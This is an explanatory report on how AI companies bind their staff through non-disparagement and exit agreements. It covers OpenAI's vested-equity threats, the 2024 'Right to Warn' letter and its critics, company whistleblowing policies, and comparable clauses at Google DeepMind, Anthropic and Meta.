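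OpenAI's legal exposure is harder to judge. One lawyer, who asked CNBC for anonymity, saw a "plausible argument" for future litigation over the treatment of staff who joined competitors, and another called that treatment "undue pressure". Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray said that private companies generally have wide discretion over repurchasing their equity. OpenAI first gave up the threat to cancel vested equity, which looked legally weaker than its control over share sales. It also lost little by doing so. If the company had truly never cancelled any vested equity, it had used that power only as a threat, and once the threat became public it mostly harmed OpenAI.

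### What the executives knew

Altman wrote in his apology that he "did not know this was happening". He may have meant that he had never heard of the cancellation clause, or only that he did not know staff were using it to pressure people who were leaving. He signed the April 2023 Aestas agreement, which is stronger evidence against the first meaning than the second. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress but did not answer the question.

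Kwon, who took the blame for the delay in catching the provision, dated it to 2019. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the lifelong non-disparagement agreements to 2017 or earlier. Both dates could be right, because OpenAI created its for-profit arm only in 2019 and could hardly have tied non-disparagement to profit units before then.

The innocent explanation is that a lawyer put a routine condition into the equity documents in 2019 and others copied it into later ones. Under this explanation, departing staff signed, so nobody had to think about what would happen if they refused, and Altman approved a long agreement on his lawyers' advice. This is quite believable for one executive and one clause, since employees with millions of dollars at stake also overlooked the 60-day rule in their own documents.

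It is less convincing for the company as a whole. The Aestas agreement dates from 2023, so somebody carried the old rule into a new document. Staff turned the rule into a threat when people hesitated, and somebody changed the threat when one former employee hired a lawyer, which leftover boilerplate does not explain. Kwon said the team caught the problem about a month before his message, which would be around 20 April, yet Lightcap signed papers with the old language as late as 29 April. It is also unclear what Altman thought departing staff were getting in return for a lifelong promise of silence. He may never have asked, or may have assumed that they received severance.

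The people who ran departures, then, almost certainly understood the threat. Whether Altman did remains unproven, even with sworn evidence. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to file an amicus brief, which lets outsiders comment on a case without becoming parties to it. The case was Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded, of betraying its nonprofit mission. Fortune (2025) reported that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them. According to The Decoder, one of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, said in an affidavit that the episode had convinced him that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement. Markov based this on the signed documents that Vox had published. His statement is good evidence of how much trust Altman lost among staff, but it adds little about what Altman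 had read. The judge refused the request, partly because the brief contained factual assertions that did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

The case went to trial in spring 2026, and Altman's honesty became one of its themes. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a member of the board that dismissed him in 2023, described a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor", and that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Under cross-examination, Altman said he did not think he had misled people in business, according to DW. Toner and Sutskever were describing his dealings with directors and executives before the exit terms became public. Their testimony makes his denial easier to doubt, but it does not show that he knew about the clause. The jury, which did not have to decide what Altman knew about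 the exit papers, took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

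## What did the "right to warn" letter ask for?

In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a group of AI workers called on AI companies to accept four principles (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They published the letter twelve days after OpenAI wrote to release former staff from their promises not to criticise it. The first principle would rule out the kind of terms OpenAI had just given up. The other three deal with confidential information and ways of reporting danger, which OpenAI's concessions had barely touched.

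Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, while Neel Nanda still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four still worked there. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known scientists, endorsed the letter.

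Nanda was the only named signatory who still worked at one of the two companies. He said in a statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #8*, that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about and had signed partly to make clear that the demand was not only about OpenAI.

Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the letter, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry. Lawrence Lessig contacted Kokotajlo after Vox's story on the exit papers and represented the group for free. By Mowshowitz's count, Lessig had eleven clients, Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees, which matches the number of OpenAI signatories. Lessig compared a right to warn to having fire alarms in schools.

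### The argument for a right to warn

The signatories reasoned in five steps:

1. AI companies know things the public does not, including what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are.
2. They have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Their financial incentives make it unwise to rely on them to volunteer it.
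3. As long as no government oversees the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
4. Broad confidentiality agreements stop those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself.
5. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers in question are not yet regulated.

The signatories quoted the companies themselves to show that the dangers were serious. The letter's footnotes include OpenAI's statement that it would "operate as if these risks are existential" and similar passages from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It would have been hard for the companies to dismiss the concern as fringe after publishing the same warning.

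Hilton gave an example of conduct that could be dangerous but legal. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, a voluntary commitment on how it will test for and handle dangerous capabilities. If the company gave the responsible team too little time to test properly, it would break a public promise but perhaps no law. An employee who noticed might find that the anonymous channels took only reports of crimes, and a confidentiality agreement would stop them from telling anyone outside. Hilton added that under OpenAI's sign-on agreements, employees could once have lost vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included breach of confidentiality. He gave OpenAI credit for retracting that clause.

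The legal step in the letter's argument has held up fairly well. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls it a significant gap that people who report a danger lack protection if they cannot point to a broken law. Two years after the letter, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) still treated this gap as a problem for Congress to fix. The letter's claim that companies have only weak duties to share information is more dated, since California passed a transparency law for frontier AI in September 2025.

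The weakest step in the letter's argument is the one about confidentiality agreements, at least as the signatories worded it. They wrote that such agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", but Kokotajlo was free to call OpenAI reckless in public that same week. He just could not publish internal evidence for it. Platformer predicted that readers who doubted AI's existential risk would see yet another warning without compelling evidence. That is a fair complaint about the letter, but it also illustrates the problem the signatories described, because any such evidence was confidential and outsiders could not tell whether it existed.

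### Criticism, anonymous reports and open debate

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders comments on each of the four principles, with definitions and invented examples. He says they still need to be worked out in detail before anyone could turn them into laws or company policies.

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce an agreement that bans criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". Hindering would include shutting a critic out of a tender offer, as well as cancelling equity. Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not said whether it would shut critics out. The principle has no exception for mutual agreements, which OpenAI had kept. It covers only criticism related to risk, so a company could still forbid a former employee to complain publicly about pay or a bad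 manager. Because it protects only vested benefits, it would not by itself prevent a critic from being fired and losing unvested equity.

The second principle asks for a "verifiably anonymous" way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Presumably "verifiably" means that employees can check the anonymity themselves instead of trusting the company. In Saunders's model version, one report goes simultaneously to every director, to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission if the matter concerns it, and to a technical expert at a government body without regulatory powers, so that no single recipient can suppress it. His example of a bad system is a phone line to one board member who can tell who is calling.

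Saunders wanted the independent organisation to keep the details secret but to have enough standing to warn the public in general terms. It might say that it had received several reports about a company and thought the company was acting irresponsibly on a particular issue. The signatories did not name an organisation that could do this. They also did not say what a recipient must do with a report, so a board could read one and do nothing without breaching the principle.

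Under the third principle, a company would support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise risks with the public as well as with the board, regulators or outside experts, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected. Saunders reads the exception narrowly, as information about how systems work that would help a rival copy them. On that reading, employees could disclose any other private company information that bears on a risk. For example, if managers said openly at work that they did not care whether their system made fair decisions, an employee could repeat that outside. OpenAI's 2024 release treated even "staffing" and "philosophies" as protected information, so a company that adopted this principle would have to narrow such definitions considerably.

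Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be "entirely uncontroversial". That seems right if the third only means that staff may voice worries in public. But Saunders reads it as already letting them publish confidential material, and it doesn't require them to try an internal channel first. This reading fits poorly with the fourth principle, which does require them to try one first.

There would also be disputes over which confidential information counts as a trade secret, since the company would normally decide first. Lawfare found a similar problem with four bills that would require AI developers to publish their safety protocols. It considered the bills' trade-secret exceptions legitimate, but also a reason to doubt that the bills would work.

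### When employees could go public

Under the fourth principle, a company would promise not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Saunders reads this as covering even trade secrets. In return, the signatories accepted that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Where none exists, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

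The letter asks that employees "retain" their freedom to report concerns to the public until their company has an "adequate" process for raising them. "Retain" is an odd word, because most of them had signed that freedom away on joining. An adequate process has to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, so a company could not rule out public disclosure by setting up an internal hotline, however well run. Probably no AI company met that standard in June 2024, so one that adopted the principle then would have had to tolerate public disclosures immediately, until it built such a process.

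The threat of disclosure was more or less meant to push companies to build a real reporting process. According to Mowshowitz, Saunders and Ziegler thought companies were unlikely to build one unless they faced consequences for not doing so. A company can remove the threat by building the process.

Saunders gives one example of a disclosure that the principle protects and one that it does not. In the first, an employee he calls Eve reports a concern anonymously under a policy that gives the company 30 days to say how it will respond. The company says nothing in that time, so she talks to a reporter and keeps the confidential details to a minimum. In the second, Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

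Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Suppose the company tells Eve on day 29 that its experts have looked into her concern and disagree with her. She may think the process has failed, while the company thinks it has worked. Saunders writes that companies should avoid retaliating against people who go public "claiming the process has failed", which suggests that Eve's own judgement would be enough. If the company decided instead, it could always find that its process had worked, and the protection would be worth very little. The independent organisation would be a natural choice to settle such disagreements, but the signatories did not give it that role.

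The principle also doesn't specify how serious a risk must be. The letter's list of risks runs from worsening inequality to human extinction, and someone who leaked evidence of a slightly biased product would have the same claim to protection as someone who leaked evidence that a model could help build a biological weapon. Because the principle is only a promise by the employer, it would not stop a business partner from suing if the leaked documents also revealed the partner's secrets.

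### Objections and replies

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, told the signatories that they were making "a serious error". In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, he accepted that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but argued that disclosing a frontier lab's confidential information can be "outright dangerous" however good the motive. He thought the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose information on their own judgement. He would have been satisfied with a narrower request for the freedom to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material.

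A document proving that a company protects its models badly can also help a thief find the weaknesses. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* says lawmakers can design protections that avoid violating trade secrets. Saunders's independent organisation is one such design, since it would receive the details under a duty of secrecy. But this only helps with confidential reports, because nobody can take the details back once a newspaper has published them.

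"Carte blanche" is too strong, because the fourth principle makes public disclosure a last resort where an adequate process exists. Achiam still had a point about whose judgement would count. But his own alternative would not help the employee in Hilton's example, who knows that the company rushed its safety tests. That employee can already say they are worried, but needs a way to tell someone outside the company why.

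Achiam also feared for trust inside the companies. Lab leaders had long tolerated staff who voiced worries about AI risk in public, he wrote, but they did not tolerate leaks. He thought product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might talk about a launch afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues asked for her view on ethical concerns in launch discussions even though they knew she might delay or stop the launch. But her example involves objections made inside the company, while Achiam was worried about people who would take them outside. His account of tolerant lab leaders is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's exit papers.

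Employees can also be wrong. A tester may see one alarming result and never hear that another team fixed the fault a week later. The signatories did not require a warning to be accurate, or even reasonable, and Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. A concern about almost any AI product would meet that definition. This is a good objection to the wording but a weaker one to the idea, because a company could easily require employees to reasonably believe their warnings, as OpenAI now does in its reporting policy. An outside expert who sees a report before the public does could also catch many mistakes.

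Mowshowitz, who was broadly sympathetic to the signatories, thought the fourth principle went too far. He did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He preferred to put the first three principles into practice and leave extreme cases to individual conscience. In his view, someone who sees a grave enough danger should break the rules and accept the consequences, although he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blackball such a person.

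His approach would deter frivolous leaks, since few people risk their careers over a trifle. But it would also deter people who are worried but unsure, some of whom will have noticed something that an outsider ought to examine. Few employees will come forward under a system that depends on people as determined as Kokotajlo.

*The open letter a disappointing focus on legalities over critical issues*, a commentary from CASMI, Northwestern University's centre for machine safety, criticises the letter from the opposite side. It asks why the former OpenAI employees wanted protection first, when they could speak out right away, write books and find other work. That is a reasonable challenge to people who had already left and could afford a lawyer. It is much weaker against the four signatories who still worked at OpenAI, and even a wealthy former employee could lose a lawsuit for publishing confidential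 documents in a book.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded on the day of the letter by pointing to channels that already existed, an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. The hotline was about two months old and the committee about a week old. Neither gave employees an independent organisation to turn to, which was central to what the signatories wanted.

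One former employee's account also gave some reason to doubt that staff could safely use the routes they had. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in June 2024 that the company had formally warned him for sharing a memo about its poor security with the board. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was the reason this was "a firing and not a warning". OpenAI's official reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner's account is only one side of the story, but if it is accurate, even telling the company's own directors carried a risk.

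AIWI's *AI Companies* reports, from interviews and an anonymous survey, that many insiders did not know, understand or trust their employers' reporting systems. One respondent found it uncomfortable even to ask about them, and a former insider said managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their policies and gives no count of the replies, so its findings are better evidence that such fears exist than of how common they are.

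### What companies have done since

No AI company appears to have adopted all four principles. Companies have made the clearest progress on written policies and anonymous channels. OpenAI published its first policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), in October 2024. It told staff to take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the hotline, now called the Integrity Line. OpenAI replaced the policy with a longer version on 12 January 2026.

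Anthropic and xAI both told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that they had whistleblowing policies but kept them private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Anthropic has since published a policy, but it covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. AIWI notes that other policies, not yet public, cover other kinds of misconduct. This is probably why AIWI still credits only OpenAI, among the six companies it compares, with a public policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) adds two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Z.ai.

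| Company | Published reporting policy | Anonymous channel | Who receives safety concerns | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024 | Yes, since April 2024 | Compliance team, which may pass them to a board committee | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, by June 2024 | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | After November 2025 |
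| Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI | No full policy | No published policy to check | No published policy to check | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | No, but its code of ethics mentions internal rules | Not stated in the code | Compliance officer, for breaches of law or company rules | November 2025 |
| Z.ai | None found | None found | None found | November 2025 |

None of the six companies in AIWI's comparison publishes results, such as how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them. Outsiders can judge a reporting channel's design from a public policy, but they cannot tell whether anyone uses it.

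OpenAI's current policy is the easiest to compare with the letter. It lists AI safety concerns as a separate category, and its first example is failure to follow the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). An employee in Hilton's position would therefore have somewhere to report such a failure. They could do so anonymously, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them.

OpenAI's process for reporting AI safety concerns is weaker than its process for ordinary misconduct. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it sets no deadline and says the review is not a formal investigation. The compliance team may decide that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee,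 so employees have no guaranteed route to the board. Outside the EU, the policy covers only people who currently work for OpenAI, whereas the signatories wanted former employees to have access too.

AIWI assessed the earlier version and shared its findings with OpenAI, which replied that a revision was already under way. AIWI still doubts that the promise not to retaliate is legally binding and that the people who handle reports are separate enough from the legal department, human resources and the executives. Anthropic's arrangement raises a similar question because its reports go to a senior company official. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other internal channels, an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions, neither of which reaches anyone outside the company.

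OpenAI employees may report to outside authorities without telling the company first, and the policy names the California attorney general's hotline as one place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. That covers the regulators in the second principle fairly well, but the independent organisation is still missing. The nearest thing is a pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards on site. The protocol in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes discussions with employees, but the programme evaluates AI systems and is not a reporting line. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the access also appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

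OpenAI's record on open criticism is mixed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company dismissed in autumn 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that staff had been able to disagree openly and consult outside safety groups, but no longer know what is allowed. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The written rules remain stricter than the third principle. OpenAI says in its statement on the policy that revealing trade secrets is still forbidden, subject to the right to make protected disclosures, and cites national security. The policy itself goes further and lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks", as misconduct, whether or not a trade secret is involved.

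OpenAI's policy has no general equivalent of the fourth principle, but its appendix for EU staff comes close. It acknowledges that European law may protect employees who go to the media after an internal or official report brought no appropriate action in time. The law may also protect them if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation. These rules cover breaches of EU law, so they may not cover a danger that no law addresses. The policy gives US staff no comparable description of when they may be able to take a safety concern to the media.

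## Do other AI companies bind their staff in the same way?

Other AI companies have made staff promise not to criticise them, but none is known to have made vested equity depend on that promise, as OpenAI did. Google DeepMind put a lifetime ban on criticism into employment contracts in Britain. Anthropic paid some departing staff to accept a ban and keep it secret. Meta used a fairly ordinary severance agreement, but Meta is the only one of the three known to have gone to an arbitrator to enforce its terms.

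### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban

On 3 November 2026 The Washington Post reported that some London employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had contracts that barred them from criticising Google even after they left. The Post had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Nobody has disclosed how many people have the clause, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had recently removed the part of its standard contract that extended the ban past employment.

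Many employees had to sign the clause to get the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). This is fairer than OpenAI's method in one way, because a recruit who dislikes the clause can turn the job down before they have years of earned pay at risk. But the clause also binds people who later resign in protest and want nothing from the company. Daniel Kokotajlo could refuse to sign OpenAI's exit papers, whereas a DeepMind employee who signed the clause on joining and later lost confidence in the company would already have given up the right to say so, before they knew what they might want to criticise.

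Sofia Liguori was in that position. She joined DeepMind as a research engineer in May 2023, in her late twenties, and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. Her job lasted about three and a half years, but the contract's ban on criticism could last half a century or more.

Her objections concerned Google's work for governments. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how, while on maternity leave, she became increasingly troubled by Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. When she returned in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about it and asked to discuss it in a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She also posted news articles in internal channels. She says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing rules against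 "aggressive language".

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". More than 600 employees, including Liguori, had petitioned chief executive Sundar Pichai against the deal. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October.

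She then criticised Google in a BBC interview, and said that her contract in principle forbade her from doing so for life. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her over her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Google's parent company, Alphabet, was worth about $3.5 trillion.

An ordinary confidentiality agreement would not have stopped Liguori from calling the two government contracts wrong, because newspapers had already reported on both. The ban on criticism did cover that opinion. She also said, in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), that an outside consultancy had warned Google that Project Nimbus could contribute to human rights violations, and had recommended that the company not supply AI tools. If any of that was still secret, Google could have objected under a confidentiality agreement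 too.

### How Google responded

After Liguori's interview, other British employees checked their contracts and found similar clauses. Some had apparently forgotten the ban or never noticed it, much as OpenAI's staff had overlooked the 60-day rule in their equity papers. Dozens of employees discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

A Google executive then told UK staff that the company would not use the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, but news reports word this assurance differently. International Business Times writes that Google "does not enforce" the restriction against former employees, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* says that it doesn't plan to, and Breese says that it will not. Only the last is a promise about the future, so a former employee could rely on it much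 more than on the other two. It is hard to know which assurance Google gave without the executive's exact words.

Current staff gained very little. The assurance covers people who have left, and under the new contracts the ban ends when the job does, so employees presumably still cannot criticise Google in public. Few companies would welcome such criticism from their own staff, and Google says it has internal channels for safety concerns. "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," a spokesperson told The Washington Post. Liguori's account of the deleted posts does not fit well with that statement, although it is only her side of the story.

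Employees also want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts. This seems reasonable, because an executive's assurance is easier to reverse than an amended contract. If Google doesn't intend to enforce the ban against former staff, it would lose nothing by giving it up in writing. OpenAI wrote to its former staff within six days of the first news report, so the paperwork can't be very hard. One of the anonymous employees suspected a motive for keeping the clause: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

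No report describes a case in which Google sued a former DeepMind employee under the clause, or connects the clause to anyone's equity. Google would also find it harder to copy OpenAI's threats over share sales, because Alphabet's shares trade on a stock exchange. The same is true of Meta and Microsoft.

### Anthropic's secret severance terms

Anthropic's agreements became public in the summer of 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI dropped its own. A post on the forum LessWrong alleged that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. The poster knew of no threat to vested equity.

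Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there. He received a cash payment and had no equity for the company to threaten. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement and negotiate changes for him. Nanda thought this unusually generous, though employers in Britain commonly pay for such advice because employees must take it before they can validly sign away most of their statutory claims. He was much better placed than the OpenAI employees who asked for another week and received a warning about their equity.

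Nanda published the main clauses. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. Because of the "or", the ban covered disparaging remarks even if they were true, and it had no end date. He could still make a protected disclosure under British whistleblower law, report a crime to the police or a regulatory breach to a regulator, and take part in an investigation.

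Anthropic's secrecy clause was in one respect stricter than OpenAI's, which covered the agreement's terms but not its existence. Anthropic's clause required both sides to keep secret "the terms and existence of this agreement" and the circumstances that led to Nanda's departure.

Nanda was still bound by this agreement in June 2024, when he signed the "right to warn" letter and said he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about. Readers could not have known that he had promised a former employer not to disparage it. He probably meant what he said. After Anthropic released him, he wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company, and that his biggest concern was its willingness to advance AI capabilities and worsen the race between companies.

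Nanda also wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely, and had not seriously considered refusing the money and walking away. His regret is a reason to doubt the argument that a paid agreement is fine because the employee is free to decline, especially since he had a lawyer and no vested equity at stake.

### What Anthropic promised afterwards

One of Anthropic's co-founders replied to the LessWrong post within days. The co-founder wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The co-founder said that Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June, that anyone who had signed them was now free to disclose that fact, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

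The co-founder also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Nanda answered that his agreement had very explicitly barred him from mentioning it. In a second reply, the company said it was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements. The co-founder probably did not know how strict some of the agreements were, but the first reply still made the secrecy sound like a drafting problem.

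Companies have an understandable reason to include a non-disparagement promise in severance agreements. A dismissed employee may tell an angry and incomplete story, and the company often cannot answer without revealing private details about that person or their colleagues. A company may also want to keep the severance amount confidential so that the next person to leave doesn't demand the same. Neither concern requires hiding the promise itself. Anthropic could have kept the payment private and still let people say, "I have agreed not to criticise my former employer," so that others would know how to interpret their silence.

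It is unclear how many people signed. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and one employee who left in June 2023 wrote that Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement. This suggests a narrower practice than OpenAI's, which sent its release to people who resigned. But Anthropic began removing the terms nine days after OpenAI announced it would drop its own, and did not say so publicly until the LessWrong post appeared about a month later. During that month, people who had signed secret agreements did not know that the company had changed its policy.

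Anthropic later promised more formally, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, job candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does use must leave people free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. A newer edition of the policy describes the company's governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP". That suggests Anthropic meant to keep the promise, though "similar" leaves room for changes. Anthropic can revise the policy, so an employee would be safer with the same words in their own contract.

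The promise also covers only safety. Someone at Anthropic who objected to a military contract, as Liguori did at Google, would have to argue that a weapon working as intended is a safety concern. Critics of the company's pay or treatment of staff would have an even weaker case. Nanda asked for a complete release and got one, so Anthropic was willing to go beyond safety in at least one case, but it did not automatically offer everyone the same release.

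### Jacob Coxon and unvested equity

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after four months in his job, two months before any of his equity would have vested. His case differs from Kokotajlo's, though both men expected to give up equity by leaving an AI company.

Coxon's grant had a six-month cliff, and he left after four months, before any of it had vested. Suppose the grant was worth $2 million over four years. An eighth of it, or $250,000, would have vested at six months. By leaving, he gave up the chance to earn that $250,000 and the rest of the grant. This was not a clawback, because the company took back nothing he had already earned.

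Coxon left with no equity because he resigned early, and he would have left with none even if he had never criticized the company afterwards. For Kokotajlo, by contrast, staying silent appeared to be worth about $2 million.

A vesting cliff can still influence when people speak. An employee with serious doubts might reasonably wait two months to reach it before resigning, and keep quiet until then for fear of dismissal. A company could also use an ordinary vesting schedule to punish a critic by firing them just before the cliff. Neither happened to Coxon, who chose to resign.

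### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on global public policy at Facebook, as Meta was then called, from 2011 until the company dismissed her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement in which she promised not to disparage the company. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir in which she accused senior executives of sexual harassment and described the company's efforts to enter China by accommodating its censors.

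Meta went to arbitration at once. On 12 March, the day after publication, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to succeed in its claim that she had broken the agreement. The arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book, to stop making disparaging remarks about Meta and, as far as she could, to prevent further publication. The order was temporary, until a full arbitration could take place. Her publisher, which had not signed the severance agreement, kept selling the book, and it reached the top of the New York Times bestseller list.

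Wynn-Williams's agreement with Meta set damages of $50,000 for each material breach. In September 2025 Louise Haigh, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons that Meta was trying to fine Wynn-Williams that amount every time she broke the order, and that she was on the verge of bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had entered into the agreement voluntarily and had not so far had to make any payments under it.

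Even so, forty breaches would cost $2 million, as much as Kokotajlo's entire holding at OpenAI, and an author can easily give forty interviews about a new book. It is hard to say whether an arbitrator would count each interview, each statement or the whole book as one breach, and the answer could change the total by millions of dollars.

Meta disputes her account. It says it dismissed her for "poor performance and toxic behavior", and that an investigation at the time found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations about its executives. After the emergency order, a spokesperson said the ruling affirmed that her "false and defamatory" book should never have been published.

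That last claim goes too far, because the arbitrator was dealing with a promise not to disparage, and according to the publisher the order did not mention the claims in the book. Meta could have sued if the book was defamatory, but the truth of Wynn-Williams's allegations would then have become a central issue. Under the severance agreement, Meta could win without a ruling on whether they were true. Meta's better argument is that she accepted severance in exchange for her promise, and it can fairly ask why she should keep the money and break the promise.

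Most of the book concerns social media, but some of her later allegations involved AI. In April 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on emerging technologies, including AI, from as early as 2015. The company called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

Meta obtained its order more than seven years after Wynn-Williams left, and within days of her book's release. This timing matters for DeepMind's staff because it shows that a company can ignore a clause for years and still use it as soon as someone says something sufficiently damaging, which is a good reason to want the clause removed in writing.

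### xAI, Microsoft and newer laboratories

No non-disparagement agreement for AI staff at xAI, Microsoft or Mistral appears to be public. The same is true of two younger laboratories founded by former OpenAI executives, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. This is only weak evidence that their staff haven't signed any. OpenAI and Anthropic both used such agreements for years before outsiders learned of them, partly because the people who had signed could not discuss them.

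SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. TechCrunch had reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could exclude current and former employees from its tender offers if they had acted dishonestly against the company or broken its written policies. It could also buy back shares for $0 each from anyone it had dismissed for cause. These powers resemble the ones that worried former OpenAI staff, but the report described no ban on criticism. It also predates the acquisition, and there is no public evidence of whether the same terms ever applied to xAI's employees.

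Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its US settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal, such as discrimination or harassment. That is a concession, but it might not help an engineer who thought a lawful product was dangerous. Microsoft has not published a full separation agreement that would show whether it also asks people not to criticise the company.

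The table includes OpenAI's 2024 terms for comparison.

| Company and agreement | When people sign | What they get | How long it lasts | Secrecy | Equity at stake | Enforcement or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 exit release | On leaving | They keep vested equity | For life | Terms secret | Yes | Dropped in May 2024, except for mutual agreements |
| Google DeepMind, some UK employment contracts | On joining | The job | For life; new contracts end the ban when the job ends | No secrecy clause reported | None reported | No known enforcement; Google says it does not apply the ban to former staff, but old contracts remain unchanged |
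| Anthropic, some severance agreements | On leaving | Cash | No end date in Nanda's agreement | Terms and existence secret in Nanda's agreement; signatories may now disclose them | No, according to Anthropic | No known enforcement; removal began in June 2024, with a promise not to enforce against safety concerns |
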